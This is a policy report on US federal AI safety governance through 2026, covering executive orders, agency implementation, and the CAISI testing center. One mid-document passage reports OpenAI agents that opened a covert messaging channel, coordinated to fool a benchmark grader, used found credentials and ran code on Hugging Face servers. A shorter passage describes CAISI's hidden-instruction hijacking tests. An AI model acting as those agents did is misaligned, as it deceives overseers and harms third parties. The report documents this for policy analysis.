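# Incentives and Implementation Challenges in US Federal AI Safety Policy

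## Who makes federal AI safety policy, and with what powers

US federal AI safety policy is the set of laws, orders and agreements through which the national government tries to keep frontier models from causing serious harm. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, usually built by a few large companies. The leading developers are American, but as of December 2026 Congress has passed no binding statute on the safety of their models, so presidents and agencies have relied on other tools.

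Federal AI safety policy covers four activities: testing models for dangerous abilities or behavior (called pre-deployment testing when done before release), reporting by developers to the government, responding to incidents, and deciding whether and to whom a developer may release a model. Copyright, privacy, discrimination in hiring, job losses and military use belong to other bodies of law. So do limits on selling AI chips to China, although the export statutes behind those limits are relevant here when officials apply them to a model.

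### The actors

Congress writes the statutes and approves funding. The president directs the agencies with the help of several White House offices, including the chief of staff, the science adviser and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Since October 2026, these have also included the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force under the Director of National Intelligence. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews draft orders and oversees agency spending.

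The Commerce Department houses the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls. It also houses CAISI, the government's center for testing AI models. The center was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and was renamed CAISSI in fall 2026, but this report uses "CAISI" for all periods. Outside Commerce, the National Security Agency (NSA) brings classified expertise in hacking and code-breaking, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian networks. States also pass AI laws, which bind companies unless federal law overrides them (preemption).

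There is still no agreement on which of these bodies should lead. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), assigns the design of a testing framework to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and lets the NSA's director decide which models it covers. Commerce has only a consulting role, through NIST, and the order does not name CAISI. The main bills before Congress would instead put a new regulator inside Commerce, as *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) points out.

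### Five instruments

A **statute** has the most force. It can compel a company to do almost anything the Constitution allows, and only a later statute or a court can undo it. Both houses of Congress must pass it and the president must sign it, unless two thirds of each house override a veto. This often takes years. On September 15, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. The same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation. Even if Congress enacted the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues rate the strongest of the current proposals, most of it would not take effect until 18 months later.

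An **agency rule** binds companies much as a statute does, if Congress gave the agency power over the matter. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the important ones and publishes a final text. This commonly takes a year or more. A court can strike the rule down. A new administration must usually go through the same procedure to repeal it, which makes rules somewhat durable. But no agency has a statute written for frontier models, so any rule about them must rely on a law that Congress passed for another purpose.

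An **executive order** is a presidential instruction to federal agencies, and it is much quicker. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service guide, describes the usual process: an agency or White House official writes a draft, OMB circulates it, other agencies comment (commonly over at least three rounds), Justice Department lawyers check its legality, and the president signs. A president who skips these steps faces no legal consequence. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that Trump signed the June 2026 order less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony over worries that a similar policy could weaken the country's technological lead.

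Executive orders are as quick to undo as to issue. A later president can generally revoke one at will, and Congress can cancel one that rests on power it delegated. President Biden's order on AI safety, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), lasted until January 20, 2025, the day Trump returned to office.

An executive order creates no new power over companies. As Richards explains, it has legal effect only if it draws on the president's constitutional powers or on a delegation from Congress. When the president's authority to act is in doubt, courts use a test from a 1952 Supreme Court case over the seizure of steel mills. Under that test, presidential power is strongest with Congress's approval, uncertain where Congress has been silent and weakest against its will. Trump's 2026 order avoids the issue by making participation voluntary. Developers may choose to give the government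 access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and one clause bars reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing.

**Older powers** are statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as export control, wartime production or computer crime. They rank fourth only because they fit AI loosely. Within their own field they carry the full force of law, and an agency can use them within days. BIS can require a license before a company sends controlled technology abroad or releases it to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export (a "deemed export"). In June 2026 an export order took two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline, which no AI safety measure had done. That month The National (2026) contrasted the White House's professed commitment to deregulation with its readiness to regulate Anthropic.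 The agency that imposes such a restriction can also lift it, and a company can challenge it only through whatever review the old statute allows.

A **voluntary commitment** is a public promise by a company to the government, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Officials and executives can agree on one in weeks and change it as fast as the technology changes, and any signatory can walk away. People who favor a light federal role see this flexibility as an advantage. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan for independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the plan as a path to self-regulation but says it leaves questions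 open.

Such a promise may not stay fully voluntary. The SI Force has since given developers until December 31 to hire outside auditors, and Hashim and colleagues think a bill requiring federal approval before each release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. A company that sells to the government or needs its export licenses also has reasons to comply that are not in the text it signed.

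### Authorization and appropriation

Congress normally gives an agency its legal powers and its money in separate acts (Saturno 2023, *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, Congressional Research Service). An authorization creates a program or agency, defines what it may do and sometimes caps its funding. An appropriation provides the money, including pay for staff, usually for a year.

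Suppose Congress passes a law that creates an office to investigate AI accidents and authorizes $20 million a year for it. The office legally exists and has duties, but it cannot hire anyone until Congress appropriates money. It can spend only what the next appropriations act provides, which might be $8 million or nothing. If the appropriations committee proposes $25 million, the $5 million above the authorized amount breaks a House rule that dates from 1837, and any member may object. If the bill becomes law anyway, the office can spend the full $25 million, because the rule governs debate in the House and does not limit what Congress can enact. Congress often appropriates money without a current authorization. The Clerk of the House cites a Congressional Budget Office finding that linked $461 billion of appropriations for 2022 to 422 expired authorizations.

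A president's executive order provides no money and, under House rules, does not by itself count as authorization for an appropriation. The June 2026 order is typical in that agencies are to carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations". It gave OMB 30 days to find out whether existing grant programs had money to spare for AI tools that detect software flaws. An agency given a task this way has to use the people, computers and expertise it already has. Those resources, together with access to the models and the legal power to act, make up its implementation capacity.

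### Six cases, 2023 to 2026

Six attempts to use these instruments make up most of the record. The entry on state laws starts with an order on a national AI policy framework, published on December 16, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). It also covers two California statutes, which LaCasse describes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

| Date | Case | Instrument |
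|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110; Trump revokes it in January 2025 | Executive order |
| November 2023 | Commerce announces the AI Safety Institute, later CAISI | Agency decision |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws; California enacts two more in September 2026 | Executive order, state statutes |
| June 2026 | An export order takes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline | Older power |
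| June–September 2026 | Trump orders a voluntary testing framework; six companies sign the Joint Commitment | Executive order, voluntary commitment |
| December 2026 | Three frontier AI bills are on the table, one as a discussion draft | Proposed statute |

### Two events that changed the politics

Four of the six entries date wholly or partly from 2026, and two events that year explain much of the crowding.

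On April 7, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld it from the public and offered it to members of Project Glasswing, a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair critical software first. The model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the people responsible for the software. Anthropic attributed this ability to the model's general skill at understanding and modifying complex programs, which suggests that a developer can build such a model without intending to make a hacking tool.

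Washington had no settled way to get access to the model. On April 17 Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, planned to ask Dario Amodei about the model. Four days later Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA, which helps protect banks and power plants, had no access, while some other agencies were already using the model and the Treasury was still asking for it. In June Defense One (2026) reported that federal technology leaders had complained privately that the National Cyber Director's office had not properly briefed them on how to use it. Anthropic had chosen its partners, and no federal statute on frontier models entitled CISA to be one of them. The European Commission had reached its own agreement for access by the time Trump signed his order on June 2, according to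 PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

The second event began on July 8, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of what they did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

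An error made some of the agents' tasks impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, those agents discovered that they could send each other messages through a shared store of software packages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, many about how to fool the program that graded the test. On July 10, one agent found working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. A day later, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and roughly 700 took part in all. Their written reasoning suggests that they were mainly looking for clues about the grading program and, to a much lesser extent, trying to steal the answers.

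OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking another company, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributed the attack mainly to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, attributed roughly 5% of the activity to the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a problem for a policy built around release, because the 30-day window in Trump's order ends when a developer shares a model with outside partners, and a model for internal use is never shared with them.

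The three outside investigators took no payment, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They report that they have disclosed anything important to their conclusions that OpenAI removed. But their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and planned fixes, which a regulator would presumably ask about first.

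By September, Congress was responding to the break-in. Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions ahead of a planned Senate investigation, and OpenAI itself was lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements, LaCasse reported. Sources close to one set of Senate negotiations said that the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had influenced their bill more than the break-in had. Coxon had warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction.

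### Four questions

The same four questions apply to each of the six cases.

1. Was there legal authority? A policy may rest on a statute that reaches AI companies, on an old law stretched to fit, or on consent.
2. Was there capacity? CISA had a mandate to protect critical infrastructure in April 2026 and still lacked the model that threatened it.
3. Whose incentives pulled which way? Companies, agencies, legislators and the White House each gain and lose something from a binding rule, and OpenAI's appeal to Congress is a reminder that a company's position can be hard to guess from its industry.
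4. Did the policy survive a change of leadership? For anything begun under Biden the test came in January 2025. Trump's own measures have yet to face it.

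## Executive Order 14110 and how agencies carry out AI orders

Biden's Executive Order 14110, the earliest of the six cases, was the main federal policy on AI safety from October 30, 2023 until Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. Most of its text assigned tasks to federal agencies. *By the Numbers* (2023), a line-by-line review by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counted 150 separate tasks for more than 50 federal bodies. The offices around the president had 25 of them and the Commerce Department 24. Twenty-one tasks concerned hiring AI specialists into government. Another 23 concerned safety in a broad sense: testing standards, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, and the risk that AI might help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon.

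About 72 percent of the order's tasks had a fixed deadline, and 94 percent of those deadlines fell within a year. The Stanford researchers suggested that the deadlines were short because agencies may already have started much of the work, and because the White House may have wanted to finish as much as possible before an election that could lead to the order's revocation.

### What agencies finished on time

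At each stage, the White House reported that agencies had met all their deadlines. In January 2024, it announced that they had finished every task due within 90 days, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024) reported the same announcement about the July 26 deadlines. On the order's first anniversary, the White House said agencies had completed more than one hundred actions, all on schedule, according to Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024).

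The Stanford group tried to confirm this independently, counting a task as implemented only if it found public evidence other than the White House's fact sheets. Of the 21 tasks due in the first 90 days, Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) confirmed 11 as done, rated eight as in progress and found no evidence either way for two. One of those two involved a Transportation Department working group mentioned only in the fact sheet. At 180 days, when 69 tasks had come due, Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order* confirmed 49, rated 11 as in progress and could not verify nine. By then, agencies had finished 54 of the order's 150 tasks. The group last updated these ratings in June 2024, so they do not cover the July deadlines or anything later.

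The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress and can see their internal records, examined a smaller sample of 13 tasks on AI management and hiring that were due in March 2024. It found that agencies had fully implemented all 13, according to *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025).

### The one compulsory duty for developers

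Section 4.2 of the order was different from the rest because it put a duty on AI companies. It covered "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) that perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. A company that was developing such a model, or intended to, had to give the Commerce Department three kinds of information:

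- its current and planned training work, and how it protected that work from attack
- who held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which are all a thief needs to run the model) and how the holder secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model

Until federal testing guidance existed, companies had to report any tests they had run on a model relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, or the model's ability to copy itself.

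Since nobody can measure in advance how dangerous a model will be, the order used computing power as a stand-in. Stanford HAI's line-by-line tracker reproduces the provisional thresholds:

| What had to be reported | Threshold | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10^26 operations | All the arithmetic done in training, counted in single calculations |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations | The same, with a limit a thousand times lower |
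| A computing cluster | 10^20 operations per second, in one data center, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | The most arithmetic the machines could do each second |

A cluster at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at full theoretical speed, would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model at the threshold of 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below that speed, so training would take longer. Reports under the cluster rule showed the government who was able to build a reportable model, perhaps before they had begun.

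A computing threshold is crude because it misses small models with unusual and dangerous skills and catches large models that are harmless. But a company knows before training starts whether it will cross the line, and the developer's intentions make no difference. That matters for a case like Claude Mythos Preview, which became skilled at hacking without special training for it. The duty also began with training, whether or not the model was released, so unlike Trump's 2026 order, it would have covered internal prototypes like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in if they were large enough.

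### The legal basis

Biden could not create this duty on his own authority, so he relied on the Defense Production Act. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, describes the act as a Cold War-era law that gives presidents powers to ensure the nation's defense. One clause lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Executive Order 13603 had delegated that power to the Commerce Department in 2012, and the department passed it on to BIS.

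In a rule published that September, BIS explained why a study of the defense industry should include safety tests on chatbots (Federal Register, 2024). Makers of aircraft, tanks, surveillance equipment and security software already used AI and would need the best models to stay competitive, so the government had to know who was building those models and whether supply would be adequate. BIS had reason to ask about tests and security because an unreliable model in a weapon could kill people, and an enemy could disable or manipulate a poorly protected one. Defense planners also needed to know what the models could do because foreign adversaries or terrorists might use them.

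This legal argument stretches a law about industrial supply, though it isn't absurd, since the Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security. The bigger limitation was that the clause let BIS demand test results but gave it no grounds to stop a release if the results were alarming. The Stanford tracker noted pushback from companies, lobbyists and members of Congress. The order was revoked before any court ruled on the argument.

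### From survey to proposed rule to nothing

On January 26, 2024, two days before its deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as building or planning such models. Commerce did not name the companies or disclose their answers. The Stanford group rated the task "in progress", partly because the order called for ongoing information, which a single survey could not provide.

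The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent version of the reporting rule on September 11, 2024, more than ten months after Biden signed the order. Companies would report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. A company that no longer met the thresholds would have to file seven quarterly reports without changes before it could stop. The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold but raised the network speed for clusters to 300 gigabits per second, as Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) explains. BIS promised to keep the reports confidential. It called the information vital for ensuring that AI met stringent standards of safety and reliability, although the proposed rule set no standard that a model had to pass.

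Public comments closed on October 11. In mid-November the rule was still a proposal, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. Trump revoked the order 101 days after the comment period ended. Because a proposal has no legal force, his officials avoided the slow repeal that a final rule would have required.

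Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, directed White House advisers to immediately review everything agencies had done under the revoked order, and it called for a new AI action plan within 180 days. It did not replace the revoked order's reporting requirement for developers. NIST once kept a web page listing its tasks and deadlines under Biden's order. NIST's page *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* now has a single sentence, which gives the dates the order was signed and rescinded.

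The older power under the Defense Production Act is still in force. The White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026) amended the 2012 delegation in March, and a second White House order of the same name changed how departments settle disputes over energy supplies in September. Neither order would have been necessary if the delegation were no longer in force. A president who wanted to survey AI developers again could probably do so within months, as Biden did.

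### The record before 2023

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) examined how agencies carried out three earlier AI mandates, all from Trump's first term: a 2019 order on American leadership in AI, a December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. These mandates bind many of the same offices as Executive Order 14110, but the findings are historical and don't measure how agencies perform today. They also don't show how well the government would regulate a frontier developer, because the mandates mainly concern research and the government's own use of AI.

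The researchers identified 45 requirements by listing every line that stated an agency "shall" do something. They sorted these by whether they had a deadline, and between late October and mid-November 2022 they searched public sources for proof that each had been met. Where a requirement was ambiguous, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt. About 27 percent were verifiably implemented, 16 percent were not implemented by their deadlines, and 58 percent could not be confirmed either way. The paper's abstract gives a looser figure, "fewer than 40 percent", which later work tends to repeat, including *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI governance.

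Agencies carried out the statute no better than the two orders. The AI in Government Act had four requirements with deadlines, and the responsible offices missed all four. Two of them fell to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, which was supposed to plan and then create a formal job category for AI specialists. OMB also missed its deadlines. Its memo on how agencies should regulate AI came out about 16 months late, and other agencies could not write their plans without it.

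The researchers checked compliance with two of the requirements agency by agency. One was the 2019 order's requirement that agencies with regulatory powers publish a plan for AI. Of the 41 agencies that seemed to be covered, five published one. The Department of Health and Human Services named 11 statutes that let it regulate AI and described four actions it intended to take. The Energy Department wrote "None" in every section of the form.

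The 2020 order also required each agency to publish an inventory of its AI uses. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies, 168 had not published one. Many of those may have had no AI to list, but among 49 agencies that an earlier study had found using AI, 23 (47 percent) had no published inventory. Some published inventories had large gaps. Customs and Border Protection, for example, left out the facial recognition system it uses on travelers, although it had a public website about the system.

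### Memos, officers and inventories since 2024

Biden's order directed OMB to tell agencies how to manage their own AI, which OMB did in memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024. Each agency had 60 days to appoint a Chief AI Officer and 180 days to publish a compliance plan. Wang and colleagues found that 30 of the 35 largest agencies had published a plan or a statement that they used no AI by October 20, 2024. That is 86 percent, compared with 12 percent for the plans under the 2019 order.

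Part of that jump comes from comparing different groups. The earlier count included independent regulators that may not have known the order applied to them, while the later one covered only large agencies, which OMB watches closely. Among all 266 agencies in the study, 30 percent had publicly named their AI officer. Still, clearer instructions and pressure from the White House seem to have worked. All 24 of the main departments and agencies published a plan, 19 of them on time, which was unprecedented.

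Of 42 agencies that filed plans, 25 said they were developing rules for generative AI and 14 mentioned safeguards and oversight for it, but only nine explained how the safeguards worked.

Trump's OMB replaced M-24-10 in April 2025 with memorandum M-25-21, which put more weight on rapid adoption but kept the Chief AI Officers, the inventories and minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses of AI. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* correctly lists the Biden memo as rescinded but doesn't show how much of it was kept. Agencies reported more than 3,600 AI uses in 2025, five times as many as in 2023, according to the Digital Government Hub's (2026) summary of a Brookings Institution study. The study, which draws on interviews with agency technologists, also found that implementation was still highly uneven.

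Agencies' inventories of their AI uses continued through two changes of president, but reporting by developers ended at the first one it faced. Congress wrote the inventory requirement into a defense act in 2022, which surely helped. But both parties also wanted agencies to use more AI, and the inventories place no burden on companies. The record does not show whether the statute or the favorable politics mattered more.

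Elsewhere, the safeguards have spread slowly. *Between Niti and Nyaya* cites a count of 407 AI-related federal funding notices, of which nine contained explicit AI guardrails.

### The people to do the work

In their 2024 plans, agencies most often named funding, staff and expertise, and technical infrastructure as barriers to responsible AI use. Federal Times' *Federal IT workers skeptical on US vows to speed AI adoption* (2024) reported similar results from a survey of 200 federal technology managers earlier that year. A lack of personnel ranked first, and 58 percent called their budgets very or extremely challenging.

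Pay is much of the problem. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, reports in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that the ordinary federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025 and the scale for top executives at $250,600, while the median software engineer at an AI company earned more than $500,000. New hires may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. Biden's order tried to speed up hiring, and OPM let agencies skip most of the usual steps for technical AI jobs, but this did not raise pay. That permission survived the order's revocation, is still in use, and runs through 2028.

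The Trump administration then cut the federal workforce heavily in 2025 and eliminated 18F, a team of software specialists inside the General Services Administration. But in December 2025 OPM announced the US Tech Force, which is to place about 1,000 technologists in agencies for one or two years, and more than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. The think tank expects a smaller bureaucracy to be more attractive to such people. Federal News Network's October 2026 commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* takes the opposite view and calls for rebuilding the government's expertise now. Two-year fellows can certainly write software, but it is more doubtful that they can run a reporting program that depends on knowing the same few companies for a decade.

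### Why an AI order ends up low on an agency's list

Shortages explain a good deal, but the Energy Department could have written something better than "None" without a machine learning expert. Agencies also have reasons to put such work last.

An executive order assigns tasks to agencies but does not fund them. Wang and colleagues found that 65 percent of agencies requested no money specifically for AI in their 2025 budget requests, although uncertainty about the budget may have been part of the reason. The others requested an average of $270,000 for the AI officer's operation, excluding the Defense Department, which requested $435 million. The salary of one specialist at the top of the ordinary federal pay scale would use nearly three quarters of that average, before benefits. Agencies mostly gave the AI officer title to existing officials, and 89 percent of the named AI officers also served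 as chief information officer, chief data officer or in another role.

Agencies face few consequences for missing deadlines. Nothing in the AI in Government Act penalized OPM or OMB for the four deadlines they missed, and GAO found a year after the Stanford search that key requirements were still unmet. Embarrassment has worked better than legal requirements. After Lawrence and colleagues released their findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation, and Congress held hearings and asked for regular updates. This pressure only works on tasks that outsiders can see, which excludes reporting on frontier models because it is confidential by design.

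Agencies also do more when an order serves their main work. The health department, which oversees AI in medical devices through the Food and Drug Administration, wrote the best plan. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the government's weather and ocean science agency, listed 36 of the Commerce Department's 49 AI uses. Lawrence and colleagues suspect that the agency was advertising its work, since a long list of scientific projects supports a request for more money. The agency did get more money. Agencies have less reason to promote a task that brings neither budget nor prestige.

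Officials can also wait for the next president instead of carrying out an order. Lawrence and colleagues raise this as a possible explanation for the weak response to the December 2020 order, which Trump issued after losing the election. They do not test it, and the order's vague definitions of "AI" and "agency" could equally explain its worst results. Under Biden, the prospect of reversal seems instead to have made the White House hurry. The July 2024 Axios article said that Trump would find repeal much harder if agencies had completed most of the tasks. Brad Carson, the head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Axios in October that it would make no sense for either candidate to throw out the new specifications and start again, but neither consideration delayed the revocation.

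The America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump, wants Congress to authorize and fund the Commerce Department center that tests AI models and a State Department bureau on emerging threats, so that a future administration cannot easily redirect them.

### How much of the failure is missing paperwork

Studies like these arguably make agencies look worse than they are, because an outside researcher who finds no record cannot tell an unfinished task from an unpublished one. The Stanford group accepts that agencies sometimes have legitimate reasons not to publish. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, had security reasons to withhold its assessments of AI risks to power grids and other infrastructure. GAO, which had better access, found nothing missing.

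The uncertainty is the gap between the lowest possible completion rate, which counts only the confirmed tasks, and the highest, which also counts every unclear task as finished.

| Tasks | Checked by | Number | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three earlier AI laws, to November 2022 | Lawrence and colleagues | 45 | 27% | 84% |
| Order 14110, due within 90 days | Stanford HAI | 21 | 52% | 100% |
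| Order 14110, due within 180 days | Stanford HAI | 69 | 71% | 100% |
| Order 14110, management and hiring tasks due in March 2024 | GAO | 13 | 100% | 100% |

For the earlier laws, the range is so wide that "fewer than 40 percent" does not mean more than 60 percent failed. The definite failures are the deadlines that passed without a result and the missing plans and inventories, since publishing them was itself the requirement. For Order 14110, the defenders are mostly right. Agencies probably finished the large majority of what was due, and did so faster than on any earlier AI order. GAO's perfect score deserves some caution because its 13 tasks were about management and hiring, which an agency can complete by appointing someone or issuing a memo.

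But meeting deadlines was a poor measure of whether the order made AI safer. The White House counted developer reporting as complete in January 2024, once BIS had sent its survey. The information needed regular updates to be useful, because developers replace their models within months. The quarterly reports that would have kept it current never became a binding requirement, so the order's one compulsory safety measure left the government with a confidential picture of the industry in early 2024.

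## The federal center that tests AI models

Trump revoked Biden's order but kept the AI Safety Institute, which MeriTalk notes emerged with a new name, CAISI, and a new mission. CAISI is the closest thing the civilian side of the government has to an expert body on frontier models, and members of both parties in Congress want to give it more money. But it has a very small budget, no permanent director and no legal power over any AI company.

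### Three names, much the same job

Under Biden, the leading developers agreed to share details of their models with the institute and to follow its testing guidelines. These promises were voluntary, as an Associated Press reporter wrote in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The institute also tested an unreleased model with its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

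In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that others had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". He promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never been able to limit anyone.

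The center's duties changed less than the rhetoric. CAISI would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks. It was newly assigned to assess rival countries' models, including for backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to control a system), and to track who is ahead in AI. It would also defend American companies against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. Lutnick told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. He did not mention the risk of developers losing control of their own systems, which happened at OpenAI thirteen months later.

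The White House added more tasks in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommended over 90 federal actions and named NIST in more than 25 of them. In slides from March, NIST (2026) lists the ones on testing:

- develop the science of measuring and evaluating AI models
- build and update evaluations related to national security
- examine Chinese frontier models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and publish the results where appropriate
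- publish guidance so that other agencies can test the AI they use
- hold meetings at least twice a year on how to build good evaluations

The plan uses "should" rather than "shall" throughout, so its recommendations to agencies are not binding. Because the president controls the center, advice from the president's staff is probably enough in practice to set its priorities, but the plan provides no funding for them.

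In fall 2026 the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

### Access by agreement

CAISI sees unreleased American models only because their developers let it. According to NIST, memoranda of understanding with the developers give the center privileged access to models before and after release. The memoranda also waive the developers' terms of service, so CAISI's staff can try to break a model's safeguards without violating the contract that binds ordinary users. CAISI shares its results with the developer in confidence.

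A second group of agreements covers joint research with outside evaluators, including METR, the RAND Corporation and the data company Scale AI. These give CAISI access to private benchmarks that it could not easily build itself. Scale published the first benchmark from its partnership, DualChem, in October 2026, 20 months after announcing the agreement. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which averaged roughly 50 percent accuracy, with the best at about 67 percent. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might have a harmful use. The government chose the subject, and Scale says it could build similar tests in any field officials care about, a claim that also promotes its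 business.

Some of CAISI's best work is on agents. An attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in an email or file that the agent will read. To measure this, CAISI built a replica of Google's office software and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files. Real attackers adapt, so a fixed set of attacks makes models look safer than they are. CAISI then built an automated attacker that uses evolutionary search to find and improve attacks, and records how much effort it takes to break each model. NIST says Chinese models proved much easier to hijack. By March 2026, four months before the Hugging Face break-in, CAISI had also published research on how agents cheat on evaluations.

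CAISI also chairs a task force on AI testing for national security, whose members include the NSA, the Energy Department and CISA. CISA's membership evidently did not give it access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

CAISI cannot require a developer to submit a model for testing, fix a flaw or delay a release. A developer that dislikes the results can ignore them and stop cooperating. CAISI can test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation, because the trained parameters are published for anyone to download. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so CAISI can test them freely, while it needs permission to test an American company's closed model.

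The terms of these agreements are also hard for outsiders to follow. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. However, two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models.

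### Directors, and a line to the White House

In April 2026, the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns was a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and nobody gave a public reason. *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reported the resignation on July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

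Since then the head of NIST has also served as the center's acting director, while running the whole standards agency. The current head is Arvind Raman, a mechanical engineer whom the Senate confirmed in May, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing on research budgets.

The center still has expertise despite the turnover. As of July, its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models follow human intentions, and Transformer reports that many people consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington. But turnover hurts the center more than it would hurt a regulator, because the center can test models only with companies' consent. Executives deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model will want to know who will be in charge. The Burns episode may also discourage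 other candidates from Anthropic, one of the few places where people learn to do this work.

In November, the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it. Critics fear political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others think a center closer to the president would have more prominence and perhaps more money.

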